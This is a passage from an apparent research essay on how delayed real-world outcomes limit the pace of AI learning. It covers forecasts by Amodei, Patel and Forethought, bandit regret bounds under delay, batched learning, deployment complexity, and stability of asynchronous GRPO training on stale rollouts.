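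"Welcome to the Era of Experience" says that learning from physical experience takes time. A new drug, for example, needs trials that nobody can complete overnight. The paper counts such waits as a safety benefit because they "may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement". This brake applies only to advances that rely on physical experience, though, and the paper's main evidence for learning from experience comes from a case without delay. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system, which can check an attempt immediately. AlphaProof therefore supports the view that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but it provides no evidence about learning from results that arrive months later.

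In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists the "speed of the outside world" among the factors that will limit very capable AI. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

But Amodei is mostly describing what AI could do for science. In a footnote quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that AI will continue to get smarter quickly, but that other factors will eventually limit its effect on the world. He also rejects the view that real-world data and social factors will leave powerful AI with little to add. He thinks AI would find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

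The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in a heading of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the external world "puts a speed limit on AI innovation". By innovation they mean developing products and applications, as distinct from inventing new AI methods. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop of better technology and better data, but this took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars.

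They attribute this difference to safety, which limited how much each round of driving could expand on the previous one, and not to late results. In the formula, L was often short because a crash is obvious immediately, and much of the time went into C, the careful testing before a wider release. They make a similar point about drug testing and economic policy, where the social harm from experiments on people limits how fast anyone can learn.

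Narayanan and Kapoor also write that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats this point for AI systems that improve themselves. Their argument therefore gives little support to the claim that late outcomes slow gains in model capability. Narayanan comes closer to that claim in a set of slides, where he writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing.

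Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the main obstacle is that models don't learn on the job. When he corrects a model's draft paragraph by paragraph, its suggestions improve, but by the end of the session it has lost what it learned about his taste, which a human editor would remember. He tells the model what is wrong within minutes, so late feedback doesn't cause this loss. Jackson and colleagues have partly removed the obstacle for coding by training on users' reactions, but their users share one set of weights, and they say they are still exploring how to tailor the agent to particular organisations.

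In his one argument about time, Patel expects progress to slow because an agent that uses a computer the way a person does may have to work for two hours before anyone can check whether it succeeded. Those two hours are the task duration T in the formula, and developers can partly offset them by running many attempts at once.

### Many copies working at the same time

One of the two main replies to the argument is that AI systems can gather experience in parallel. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model working on separate tasks. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that gives scientists a new tool, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. Some of these discoveries depend on earlier ones, but he believes most are independent, so researchers could work on many at once. Patel adds that copies of a model could combine what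 they learn, which people cannot do. He expects this to make models improve very quickly once they can learn on the job.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience of that job to learn from. Learning skills specific to one role would take longer, because the system would have to follow the one person who does that work.

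Those 300 years of recordings would contain no result that took more than four months to appear. Suppose the 1,000 people answer calls for the telephone company, whose customers have annual contracts. When the recording ends, the average conversation is two months old, so the company has seen only about a sixth of the departures that will follow those conversations. Recording 10,000 people would give it ten times as many conversations, but it would still have seen the same fraction of the departures.

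The system could still learn something about the rest from the recordings. A person who has handled complaints for ten years has seen which customers left, and a model that copies that person learns some of the same lessons without the wait. Silver and Sutton would object that the model also copies the person's mistakes and cannot learn anything people don't already know. Imitation could therefore quickly bring an agent close to the level of an experienced employee, and the delay would matter more after that.

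Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can gather this experience so freely. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a system may have to learn separately in each one, and privacy concerns restrict what firms can share. Forethought answers that an AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm expects to earn in profits, or train a version that only that firm may use. It concedes that private versions would learn more slowly than one trained on pooled data and that some firms might still refuse, but it expects competition to weaken their resistance over time.

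Extra copies may also bring diminishing returns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects the first thousand copies of a consulting agent to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. When outcomes arrive late, running many copies makes each of the year's few updates better informed, but it does not let the developer test one update before making the next.

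### Skills from fast tasks

The other main reply is that an agent can practise on tasks with quick results and apply what it learns to slow ones. AI Futures Project notes that people handle long projects as a series of shorter ones. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, but at any one time he was programming the site, raising money or hiring. An agent that had mastered such stages, and had learned to plan and to combine skills, might not need to practise twenty-year projects. AI Futures Project therefore expects that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks. The weakness of this reply is that a stage may take longer to judge than to complete. A founder can hire somebody in a month and discover two years later that it was a mistake.

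Forethought relies instead on learning algorithms carrying over to new tasks, though it accepts that trained networks adapt badly to them. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve it at an increasing rate inside data centres, where they can study their own work directly. They would then develop an algorithm that learns a new job from as few examples as a person needs. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year after that. It expects data shortages to slow the research phase, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

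In his December essay, Patel calls a plan of this kind implausible because it requires an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had already disagreed in a reply to Patel's June essay. He expects AI programmers to speed up research so much that flexible learning on the job soon follows. He puts a 50% chance on this by the end of 2028, while Patel says 2032. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a company adds new training every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. If results took 90 days, the company would make many updates before seeing the results of earlier ones, and it would still complete fewer than four cycles a year in which each update builds on the results of the last.

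In another reply to the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A colleague may tell them, or they may judge the outcome themselves. He suggests that developers could train an AI system on both kinds of feedback, though a system that judges an outcome still has to wait for it. He also says that current systems learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own work reliably, particularly when training also rewards them for a favourable judgement.

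A better learning algorithm would help an agent learn more from each dependent cycle, but it would not make customers renew or defects surface any earlier. If it removed 60% of the remaining errors in each cycle instead of 1%, four cycles would remove as many errors as 365 did before. In the year that Forethought allows for learning most jobs, an agent could complete about one cycle on outcomes that take a year. It would therefore have to be nearly competent before its first such result arrived. Whether it could be depends on how well skills from simulations and other fast tasks carry over to real work.

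## How many updates learning needs

An agent trained on 90-day outcomes completes fewer than four learning cycles a year in which each cycle builds on the results of the last, whether it handles a thousand conversations a day or a million. More conversations give each update more data to learn from. Theorists have worked out, for problems much simpler than a real agent's work, how far this makes up for having few updates. It depends mainly on whether the environment stays the same and whether the agent can try everything it needs to at once.

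### Repeated choices among fixed options

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K fixed options. For example, the telephone company might have two ways of replying to billing complaints. After each choice, the learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 but doesn't find out what the other options would have earned. Theorists measure the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the single best option. If one reply keeps 90% of customers and the other keeps 80%, each use of the worse reply adds 0.1 to the expected regret.

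*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of a delay depends on how the rewards behave. In a stochastic problem, each option has a fixed average reward with random variation around it, and a delay adds a fixed amount to the regret. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, as if an opponent were choosing them, and a delay multiplies the regret.

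Both effects depend on the number of outstanding results, meaning rewards that have not yet arrived for choices already made. Suppose the company handles 1,000 complaints a day and learns after 90 days whether each customer stayed. From day 90 onwards, 90,000 results are outstanding.

For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy waits for the result of one choice before making another. If every copy is waiting when a new complaint comes in, the method starts another copy. The company would need 90,001 copies, and each would make only about four choices in a year. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it typically does, the copies' combined regret is √90,001, or about 300, times what it would be without the delay.

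A stochastic problem doesn't require this division, because a result from 90 days ago describes today's customers as well as a new one would. The learner loses reward only on the choices it makes before the results arrive.

When delays vary at random, the number of outstanding results depends mostly on the mean delay. Under Joulani and colleagues' formula, random delays with a mean of 90 days would leave at most about 92,000 results outstanding during the year, only slightly more than a fixed 90-day delay would. But the mean can be far above the median. In the nf-core data on merge times, it was 16 times the median, so a developer who planned with the median would underestimate the number of outstanding results by a factor of 16.

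### The cost of a 90-day delay over one year

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give newer bounds that match the best possible ones up to logarithmic factors. With constants left out, the regret after T rounds is at most

$$\sigma_{\max}\,\bar{\Delta}\;+\;\log T\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\ \ \text{(stochastic)},\qquad \sqrt{D}+\sqrt{KT}\ \ \text{(adversarial)}$$

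Δ<sub>i</sub> is the gap between the average reward of option i and that of the best option. The Δ with a bar is the average gap over all K options, counting the best option's gap as zero, and σ<sub>max</sub> is the largest number of results outstanding at any time. D is the total delay over all T choices, measured in rounds. A single algorithm achieves both bounds, even when the kind of problem isn't known in advance. It starts by treating the rewards as stable, but occasionally retries rejected options. If their results change by more than chance would explain, it switches to a method for adversarial problems.

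In one year the company handles T = 365,000 complaints. Each result arrives 90,000 rounds late, so D is 365,000 × 90,000, or about 33 billion, and its square root is about 181,000. With two replies and a gap of 0.1, the bounds are:

| | No delay | 90-day delay, 2013 bound | 90-day delay, newer bound | Choosing by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 130 | 9,100 | 4,600 | 18,250 |
| Adversarial | 850 | 256,000 | 182,000 | at most 182,500 |

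The stochastic figure comes from the first 90 days, when the company has no results and can only divide the complaints evenly. In that time 45,000 customers get the worse reply, at a loss of 0.1 each, or 4,500 in total. After that, results arrive fast enough to show almost at once which reply is better. The loss occurs only once, so the total is still 4,500 after ten years.

Choosing between two options by coin toss earns, on average, at least half of what the better option earns, so its regret cannot exceed half of T. A regret bound for two options is informative only if it is lower than that. The adversarial bound reaches half of T when the delay is about a quarter of the period, and 90 days is almost a quarter of a year. Over a single year, the bound therefore guarantees practically nothing beyond what a coin toss does. Over ten years, the same delay gives a bound of about 16% of T, which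 is informative. Because the formula leaves out constants, the exact point at which the bound becomes informative is uncertain.

The stochastic bound is of little use once the delay is as long as the whole period, because no results arrive in time to guide decisions. It is also of little use when the gap is very small. In the one-year example, a gap below about one percentage point is so hard to detect that the bound exceeds the loss from choosing by coin toss all year.

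If the company handled 10,000 complaints a day instead of 1,000, it would have ten times as many rounds and pending results. The loss from the delay would stay at 1.2% of the rounds in the stochastic case and about 50% in the adversarial one. The extra volume would reduce the share of reward lost to random noise in the results, but it wouldn't shorten the 90-day wait for the first results.

### Learning in a few large batches

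A developer who releases a new checkpoint every few months works in batches. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) studies this restriction, motivated by clinical trials in which doctors treat groups of patients at the same time. The learner divides T trials into M batches, chooses one of two options in each trial, and can use a batch's results only after the batch ends.

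Their method splits each batch evenly between the options, then compares the average rewards. If one option is clearly better, the learner uses it for all the remaining trials. In the last batch, the learner uses whichever option has the higher average, even if the comparison is undecided, because no later trials would benefit from further experiments.

In the worst case, the regret is about

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

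again without constants and logarithmic factors. The worst case is a gap of intermediate size. A tiny gap costs little even if the learner never detects it, and the learner detects a large one quickly. For a billion trials, the formula gives:

| Batches | Updates between batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 139,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 63,000 |
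| 5 | 4 | 44,000 |
| One per trial | 999,999,999 | 32,000 |

With four batches, the learner is within a factor of two of one that updates after every trial. In general, about log log T batches are enough for T trials, which means taking the logarithm of T twice. For a billion trials, this is about three to five batches, depending on the base of the logarithm. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options. It also proves that a learner cannot reach the best worst-case rate if the number of batches grows more slowly than log log T, even if it chooses the size of each batch after seeing the earlier results.

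When one option is clearly better, getting the lowest possible regret takes more batches. Gao and colleagues found that about log T batches are enough, or around 21 for a billion trials. If outcomes arrive late and each cycle takes 97 days, the 20 updates between those batches would take more than five years. But stopping at four batches loses little in practice. With a gap of 0.1 between the options, the formula from Perchet and colleagues gives a regret of at most about 20,000 in a billion trials, ignoring constant factors.

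The sizes of the batches matter as much as their number. In Gao and colleagues' schedule, the first of four batches ends after about 63,000 trials, the second after 16 million and the third after 250 million, so the learner makes its uninformed choices in a very small first batch. A deployed agent with 90-day outcomes can finish 63,000 tasks in a day, but it has to keep working while the results come in. At a steady volume, it does about a quarter of the year's work before the first update. The company can keep most customers on an established version and give the new one to a few, which limits the harm if the new version is worse but delays the benefit if it is better.

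These results require stable rewards. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) proved that with adversarial rewards, any algorithm with B batches has regret of at least order T/B over T trials, because the rewards can change at the start of a batch and the learner cannot respond until it ends. With two options and a billion trials, matching the best rate takes about 22,000 batches instead of four. Parallel work can therefore replace almost all updates when the environment stays the same and the options exist from the start, but not when the environment changes arbitrarily.

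### Tasks in which one step leads to the next

An agent's actions also determine which situations it reaches later. For instance, an agent that never gets a program to run learns nothing about faults that appear only at runtime. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many times a developer has to deploy a new policy for an agent to learn this kind of task.

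Huang and colleagues define deployment complexity as the number of deployments a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy within a small margin ε of the best one. In each deployment, the current policy produces up to N rollouts of H steps, and the developer can change the policy only after the deployment ends. Huang and colleagues assume that d numerical features describe every action in every situation, and that the rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation depend linearly on those features.

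Huang and colleagues proved that learning with deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, can require on the order of d × H deployments, even with unlimited rollouts in each one. Their proof uses a task shaped like a corridor. At each step, the agent can continue along the corridor or enter one of d − 1 side rooms. A side room offers no further choices and leads to a good or a bad result. The two results are equally likely in every side room except one, where the good result is slightly more likely. The learner has to find that room.

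A deterministic policy enters the same side room in every rollout, so a million rollouts measure that room very precisely but provide no information about the others. With ten features and 20 steps, there are 9 × 19 = 171 rooms. A learner that has made only half as many deployments as there are rooms still fails at least one time in ten. To fail less often, it needs at least 86 deployments, which would take more than 22 years at 3.8 deployments a year.

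A randomised policy can visit all 171 rooms in one deployment. A million rollouts would send almost 6,000 through each room, enough to distinguish a room where the good result has a 55% chance from one where it has a 50% chance. A company can get a similar effect by giving different users different deterministic versions. Language-model agents usually choose their actions partly at random, so the d × H result doesn't apply to them directly.

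Randomising is not enough if the agent also has to find its way along the corridor. In a second construction, only one of the d doors at each step leads onward, and the learner doesn't know which. An agent that guesses among ten doors gets through each step one time in ten, so a million rollouts reach about six steps into the corridor. The next deployment can go straight to that point and explore about six more. In general, the number of deployments grows at least in proportion to H/log<sub>d</sub>(NH).

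By this rough calculation, an agent that takes 200 steps needs 34 deployments with a million rollouts each, which would take nearly nine years at 3.8 deployments a year. With a billion rollouts each, the agent gets about nine steps further per deployment and needs 23 deployments, or six years. A thousandfold increase in parallel rollouts reduces the number of deployments by about a third. To finish in a single deployment, the company would need around 10<sup>200</sup> rollouts. Huang and colleagues exclude such solutions by requiring that N grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

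In a course of medical treatment, patients may refuse to continue if an early stage doesn't work, and doctors then have too few cases to learn about the later stages. Similarly, if customers hang up during the first minute, an agent that is supposed to negotiate a contract at the end of the call has too few negotiations to learn from.

Huang and colleagues also designed algorithms that come close to these limits. One uses randomised policies and learns the task in H deployments, one step of the task at a time, provided that some policy can reach every relevant kind of situation often enough. For deterministic policies, they show that extra deployments can reduce the number of rollouts needed. With about 2dH deployments, the number of rollouts required in each grows with 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, so a tenfold smaller margin requires 10,000 times as many, compared with about 250 times as many when there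 are about 6dH deployments. It is still unknown whether this trade-off is the best possible.

### Gradient steps and deployments

A gradient step is the small change in a model's weights that a training program computes from one batch of rollouts. Training usually takes many gradient steps, and a developer can take several between one deployment and the next.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps because they average out more of the noise in each gradient. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the exchange with the equation

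$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

Here S is the number of steps and E the number of examples that training needs to reach a given level of performance. S<sub>min</sub> is the minimum number of steps, which training approaches with extremely large batches, and E<sub>min</sub> is the minimum number of examples, which it approaches with very small ones. The critical batch size is E<sub>min</sub>/S<sub>min</sub>. At that size, training takes 2S<sub>min</sub> steps and 2E<sub>min</sub> examples.

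Suppose that a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least a million examples, so that the critical batch size is 1,000:

| Examples per batch | Steps | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

Until the batch reaches the critical size, enlarging it saves many steps and requires few extra examples. Beyond that size, enlarging it requires many more examples and saves hardly any steps. Parallel work cannot reduce the number of steps below 1,000.

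If every step had to use outcomes from the policy that the previous step produced, those 1,000 steps would take more than 260 years at 3.8 cycles a year. A developer could instead split the 90,000 conversations from one 90-day period into 90 batches of 1,000 and take a step on each. But after the first step, the data no longer come from the policy being updated, and too many steps on such data can make training unstable. If 90 steps per deployment were the safe maximum, 1,000 steps would need 12 deployments and take a little over three years, no matter how many customers the company had.

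Recent measurements suggest that the number of updates keeps rising in larger training runs, even as batches grow. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, and searched for the best batch size at each of several computing budgets. A tenfold increase in computing power raised the best batch size by a factor of 2.5 in Starpilot and 1.8 in Craftax. Combined with their results for the best model size, these figures imply about 1.5 times as many updates in Starpilot and twice as many in Craftax.

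These figures may not apply to language-model agents. Zheng and colleagues trained convolutional networks, an older design common in image processing, from scratch. They also looked for the best result from a fixed amount of computing, which differs from the critical batch size. A developer who has to wait 90 days for new outcomes may accept a larger, less efficient batch to save steps.

### Longer horizons and noisier updates

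In Cotra's report, training needs more data when the effective horizon is longer. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested a version of this relationship on a simple task. A network labelled handwritten digits and immediately received a reward of 1 for each correct label. The researchers varied how far back the training algorithm assigned credit for a reward, from one label to about 256.

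With a horizon of one, the algorithm credits each reward only to the label that earned it. With a longer horizon, it also credits earlier labels that had nothing to do with the reward, which adds noise to the gradient. According to the paper's calculation, the variance of the gradient is roughly a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon, and the number of examples needed should follow the same pattern.

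The measurements mostly agreed. The number of labels the network had to try before reaching 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with the horizon, although the fit was worse for short horizons and larger models. When the horizon is long enough that the constant matters little, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the data required.

Hilton and colleagues note that doubling the batch size exactly compensates for a doubling of the gradient's variance, so this extra noise does not have to mean more updates. A company with enough customers could collect the larger batch in the same number of days. A long horizon of this kind therefore raises the number of rollouts each update needs, while feedback latency limits how often an update can build on the last one.

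No reward in the experiment was delayed, and the digits appeared at random regardless of the network's earlier answers. So the network, unlike the agent in Huang's corridor, never had to discover a useful action that would lead it to new situations. Hilton and colleagues speculate that, in more general tasks, the horizon depends on how long rewards are delayed relative to the actions the agent is currently learning, but their experiment doesn't test this.

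### Assumptions that fail for deployed agents

A bandit learner has to find the best of several options that all exist from the start, whereas training creates a new policy with every update. The telephone company can try ten existing checkpoints on different customers at the same time, but it can't try the next checkpoint until it has the results to train it on. The finding that a few batches are enough therefore applies better to choosing among finished versions than to improving an agent through a long series of corrections.

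Bandit theory also usually assumes that each choice eventually receives its own reward, but a coding agent typically receives one result for the whole task. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a system that chooses one of several adjustments to a model's internal activity at every turn. The simplest solution is to use the same adjustment throughout a task, so that the final score can be attributed to it. For tasks of 100 turns, this gives a regret bound ten times the bound for a learner that receives a separate score for every turn. The paper reduces this bound by predicting the reward of each adjustment in advance and correcting the predictions when the task ends. The size of the reduction depends on how accurate the predictions are.

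The adversarial analysis by Joulani and colleagues assumes that the length of a delay doesn't depend on what the learner chose. For code, the delay often does depend on the choice, as in the earlier example where one way of writing code caused more defects but they took longer to surface. Their stochastic analysis allows different options to have different delays, but it still assumes that every result arrives. A sound code change never produces a defect report.

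Real environments also fall between the stochastic and adversarial cases. Customers' wishes, competitors' prices and the code an agent works on all change over time, but nobody arranges the changes to defeat the learner. In the one-year example, where the two bounds were 4,600 and 182,000, an actual company's loss could lie almost anywhere between them, depending on how much its customers change within 90 days.

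For a language-model agent, the most important assumption may be that the learner starts with no knowledge of the task. The corridor takes many deployments because a new agent can reach only the first few steps. An agent built on a trained language model may complete all 200 steps of a typical task in its first deployment, even if it does some badly. Its first batch of outcomes then contains information about every stage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their lower limits can fall when the learner can reach all the important situations from the start. The agent is still slow to discover strategies it almost never tries, and situations that arise only after it has adopted those strategies.

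## Training on results produced by an older version of the agent

If the telephone company updates its agent every week but waits 90 days for renewal results, every update trains on conversations that an older checkpoint handled. The policy lag, which is the number of updates between the policy that produced a rollout and the policy now trained on it, is about 13 in this case.

AI developers have a smaller version of this problem inside their own data centres. Long rollouts take time to generate, so many developers use asynchronous training, which keeps their machines busy by generating new rollouts while training on earlier ones. The policy that generated the rollouts is then usually a few updates old, and researchers have increased this lag to find out how much training can tolerate. Most of their experiments use mathematics problems, which a program scores immediately, so they show the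 effect of an old policy but not of a late outcome.

### Reweighting the older agent's rollouts

In the earlier coding example, the current agent writes a test first with probability 0.8, but its training data come from a checkpoint that did so only half the time. The importance ratio corrects for this difference. It divides an action's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout, written μ (mu):

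$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for writing a test first and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for changing the code directly. Each old rollout is weighted by the ratio for its action, which corrects for the old data having too few rollouts with a test. The old rollouts earned 0.55 on average. After reweighting, the average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is what the current agent earns. The same weights give the correct gradient of 0.1, whereas the uncorrected data gave a gradient in the wrong direction.

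Reweighting the rollouts works only if the older checkpoint tried both actions. If it had never written a test first, its rollouts would contain no information about how well that works, however they were weighted.

For a whole rollout, the ratio is the product of the ratios of all its actions, and products of many numbers can become very large or very small. Suppose an agent makes T independent choices between two actions, and the older policy took each action half the time. If the current policy takes the first action with probability 0.5 + d, the two ratios are 1 + 2d and 1 − 2d. The average weight of a rollout is still 1, but the average squared weight is (1 + 4d²)<sup>T</sup>. The number of old rollouts needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to that figure. To match 1,000 on-policy rollouts, a developer would need:

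| Current probability of the first action | 10 choices | 50 choices | 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1,020 | 1,080 | 1,380 |
| 0.55 | 1,100 | 1,640 | 7,300 |
| 0.60 | 1,480 | 7,100 | 2.6 million |
| 0.80 | 21,600 | 4.8 billion | 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

A shift of two percentage points does little harm even over 200 choices, but a shift of ten points makes the old data almost useless. Language models make a choice at every token, so a long rollout can contain many thousands of choices, but most of these choices barely change between updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), 80% to 95% of tokens remained effectively on-policy, even when the training program used each batch of rollouts for 16 updates.

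*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four rollouts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, it falls to 169/103, or about 1.6. The update then depends mostly on a single rollout, which may have succeeded by luck.

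### Lags at which training collapses

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common variant of the policy gradient. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the mean of the group's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO multiplies these scores by the importance ratio of each token and clips the result, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction of the update.

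Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models, with one billion and three billion weights, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They gave the machines that generate rollouts new weights only once every S updates, so the lag rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Some runs collapsed, meaning that the reward suddenly fell by a large amount. Both models collapsed after the same number of updates:

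| Updates between refreshes (S) | Rate 10<sup>−6</sup> | Rate 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Rate 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Rate 10<sup>−7</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of S and the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> or less stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> or more collapsed. Doubling S therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. The product matters because it approximates how far the weights can move between two refreshes, and 30 tiny updates may change the agent less than three large ones.

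In the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Several of these runs improved at first, so a rising reward does not mean that a run is safe from collapse. In longer runs with S = 32, the three-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at learning rates of 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and below. These results cover a narrow range of intervals, mostly with one run per setting, and the researchers could tell when a run collapsed only to the nearest refresh.

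In an earlier experiment by Xu, Su and colleagues (*GAC*, 2026), lag also affected when training collapsed. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights collapsed after about 220 updates at a lag of 8, 150 at a lag of 16, and 130 at a lag of 32. Without lag, it trained stably. Song and colleagues found the same collapse time at every interval, but their theory allows the interval to matter when drift in the weights has not yet reached full speed, which might explain the difference.

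Xu and colleagues also compared the directions of successive gradients. These were nearly perpendicular in training without lag, but with lag they often pointed in similar directions, because each update responded to behaviour that earlier updates had already changed. The telephone company's daily corrections to its credits overshot for the same reason. Xu and colleagues describe this alignment as an early warning of collapse. Song and colleagues found it less useful near the limit of stability, where the alignment rose only shortly before the reward fell.

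*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces training collapse on old rollouts to a small class of updates from failed rollouts. These updates come from the tokens that follow a token the current policy has almost stopped producing. The model can still learn from the rest of the old data.

Software details can change these results. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics and refreshed the rollout machines every 96 updates. With GRPO, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. Pan found that the clipping had never taken effect because verl, a widely used training program, had computed each ratio against probabilities recalculated with the current model, which made every ratio exactly 1. Song and colleagues also used verl. Their formula divides by the probabilities of the policy that generated the rollouts,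 but if their software recalculated those probabilities in the same way, their limits describe GRPO without a working correction.

### Methods that tolerate more lag

The simplest remedy is to cap the importance ratio. This stops a few rollouts from dominating an update, but it also removes part of the correction. With a cap of 1.2 in the two-action example, the estimated gradient is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6/0.8 − 0.5 = −0.05, which again points the wrong way. Subtracting the average reward from each reward first would restore the right direction here.

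In Pan's experiment, capping each token's ratio at 2 prevented the collapse, and final accuracy was 76% to 79%. Each run lasted only 100 updates, so nearly all of the training used rollouts from the initial model. But Huang and colleagues found that methods that cap ratios eventually failed on the same kind of problems at a lag of 12. They also tested masking, which discards tokens or rollouts with extreme ratios. One masking rule discarded every rollout.

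A method called variance control reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. If the effective sample size drops to a hundredth of its normal value, the learning rate drops to a tenth. The method also subtracts from each reward a baseline chosen to minimize noise in the gradient. With both changes, a model with seven billion weights trained stably at a lag of 128 and matched training without lag.

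For longer tasks, Huang and colleagues tested only a lag of 2, allowing the model up to five tool calls per problem. Capping the ratios of whole rollouts made training collapse even at that lag. Training with variance control remained stable and reached 27.8% accuracy, slightly above the best result without lag (26.7%), in 169 hours of processor time instead of 420. This experiment is the closest to an agent's work, though five tool calls is far fewer than the 200 steps of a long coding task.

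Xu and colleagues instead change the direction of the update. Their method shrinks the part of a gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two gradients are very similar. At a lag of 16, a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 53.8% without lag and 48.0% when ordinary GRPO was used with the lag.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use no importance ratios as weights. They train the model towards a fixed target, an improved version of the policy that produced the data:

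$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the task, y is the response and r is its reward. The number β (beta) controls how far the target may be from the old policy. If the old policy solves a problem half the time, the reward is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, and β is 1, then the target solves it e/(e + 1), or 73%, of the time. Further updates on the old data bring the model closer to 73% but not beyond it.

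| Method | Largest lag without collapse | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Capped token ratios (Pan) | 95, in a run of 100 updates | School mathematics, 1.5 billion weights |
| Reduced gradient alignment (Xu and colleagues) | 32 | Competition mathematics |
| Variance control (Huang and colleagues) | 128, but only 2 tested on long tool-use tasks | Seven billion weights for the lag of 128 |
| Regression towards a target (Ritter and colleagues) | About 400 | Programming, 14 billion weights |

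A developer can also prevent large lags. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a system that sends new weights to the machines while they are still generating a response. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) distinguish the lag that builds up while the model generates a rollout from the lag that builds up while the finished rollout waits for training. Their system discards surplus rollouts from the queue, starting with the most outdated. It matched the performance of training without lag using 47% less processor time. In their experiments, even a moderate lag noticeably slowed early learning when rollouts could be up to eight updates old.

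These systems shorten a wait caused by the training process. If outcomes take 90 days, keeping the lag to eight versions or fewer requires updating the agent no more than once every 11 days.

### An update every five hours with a 90-day delay

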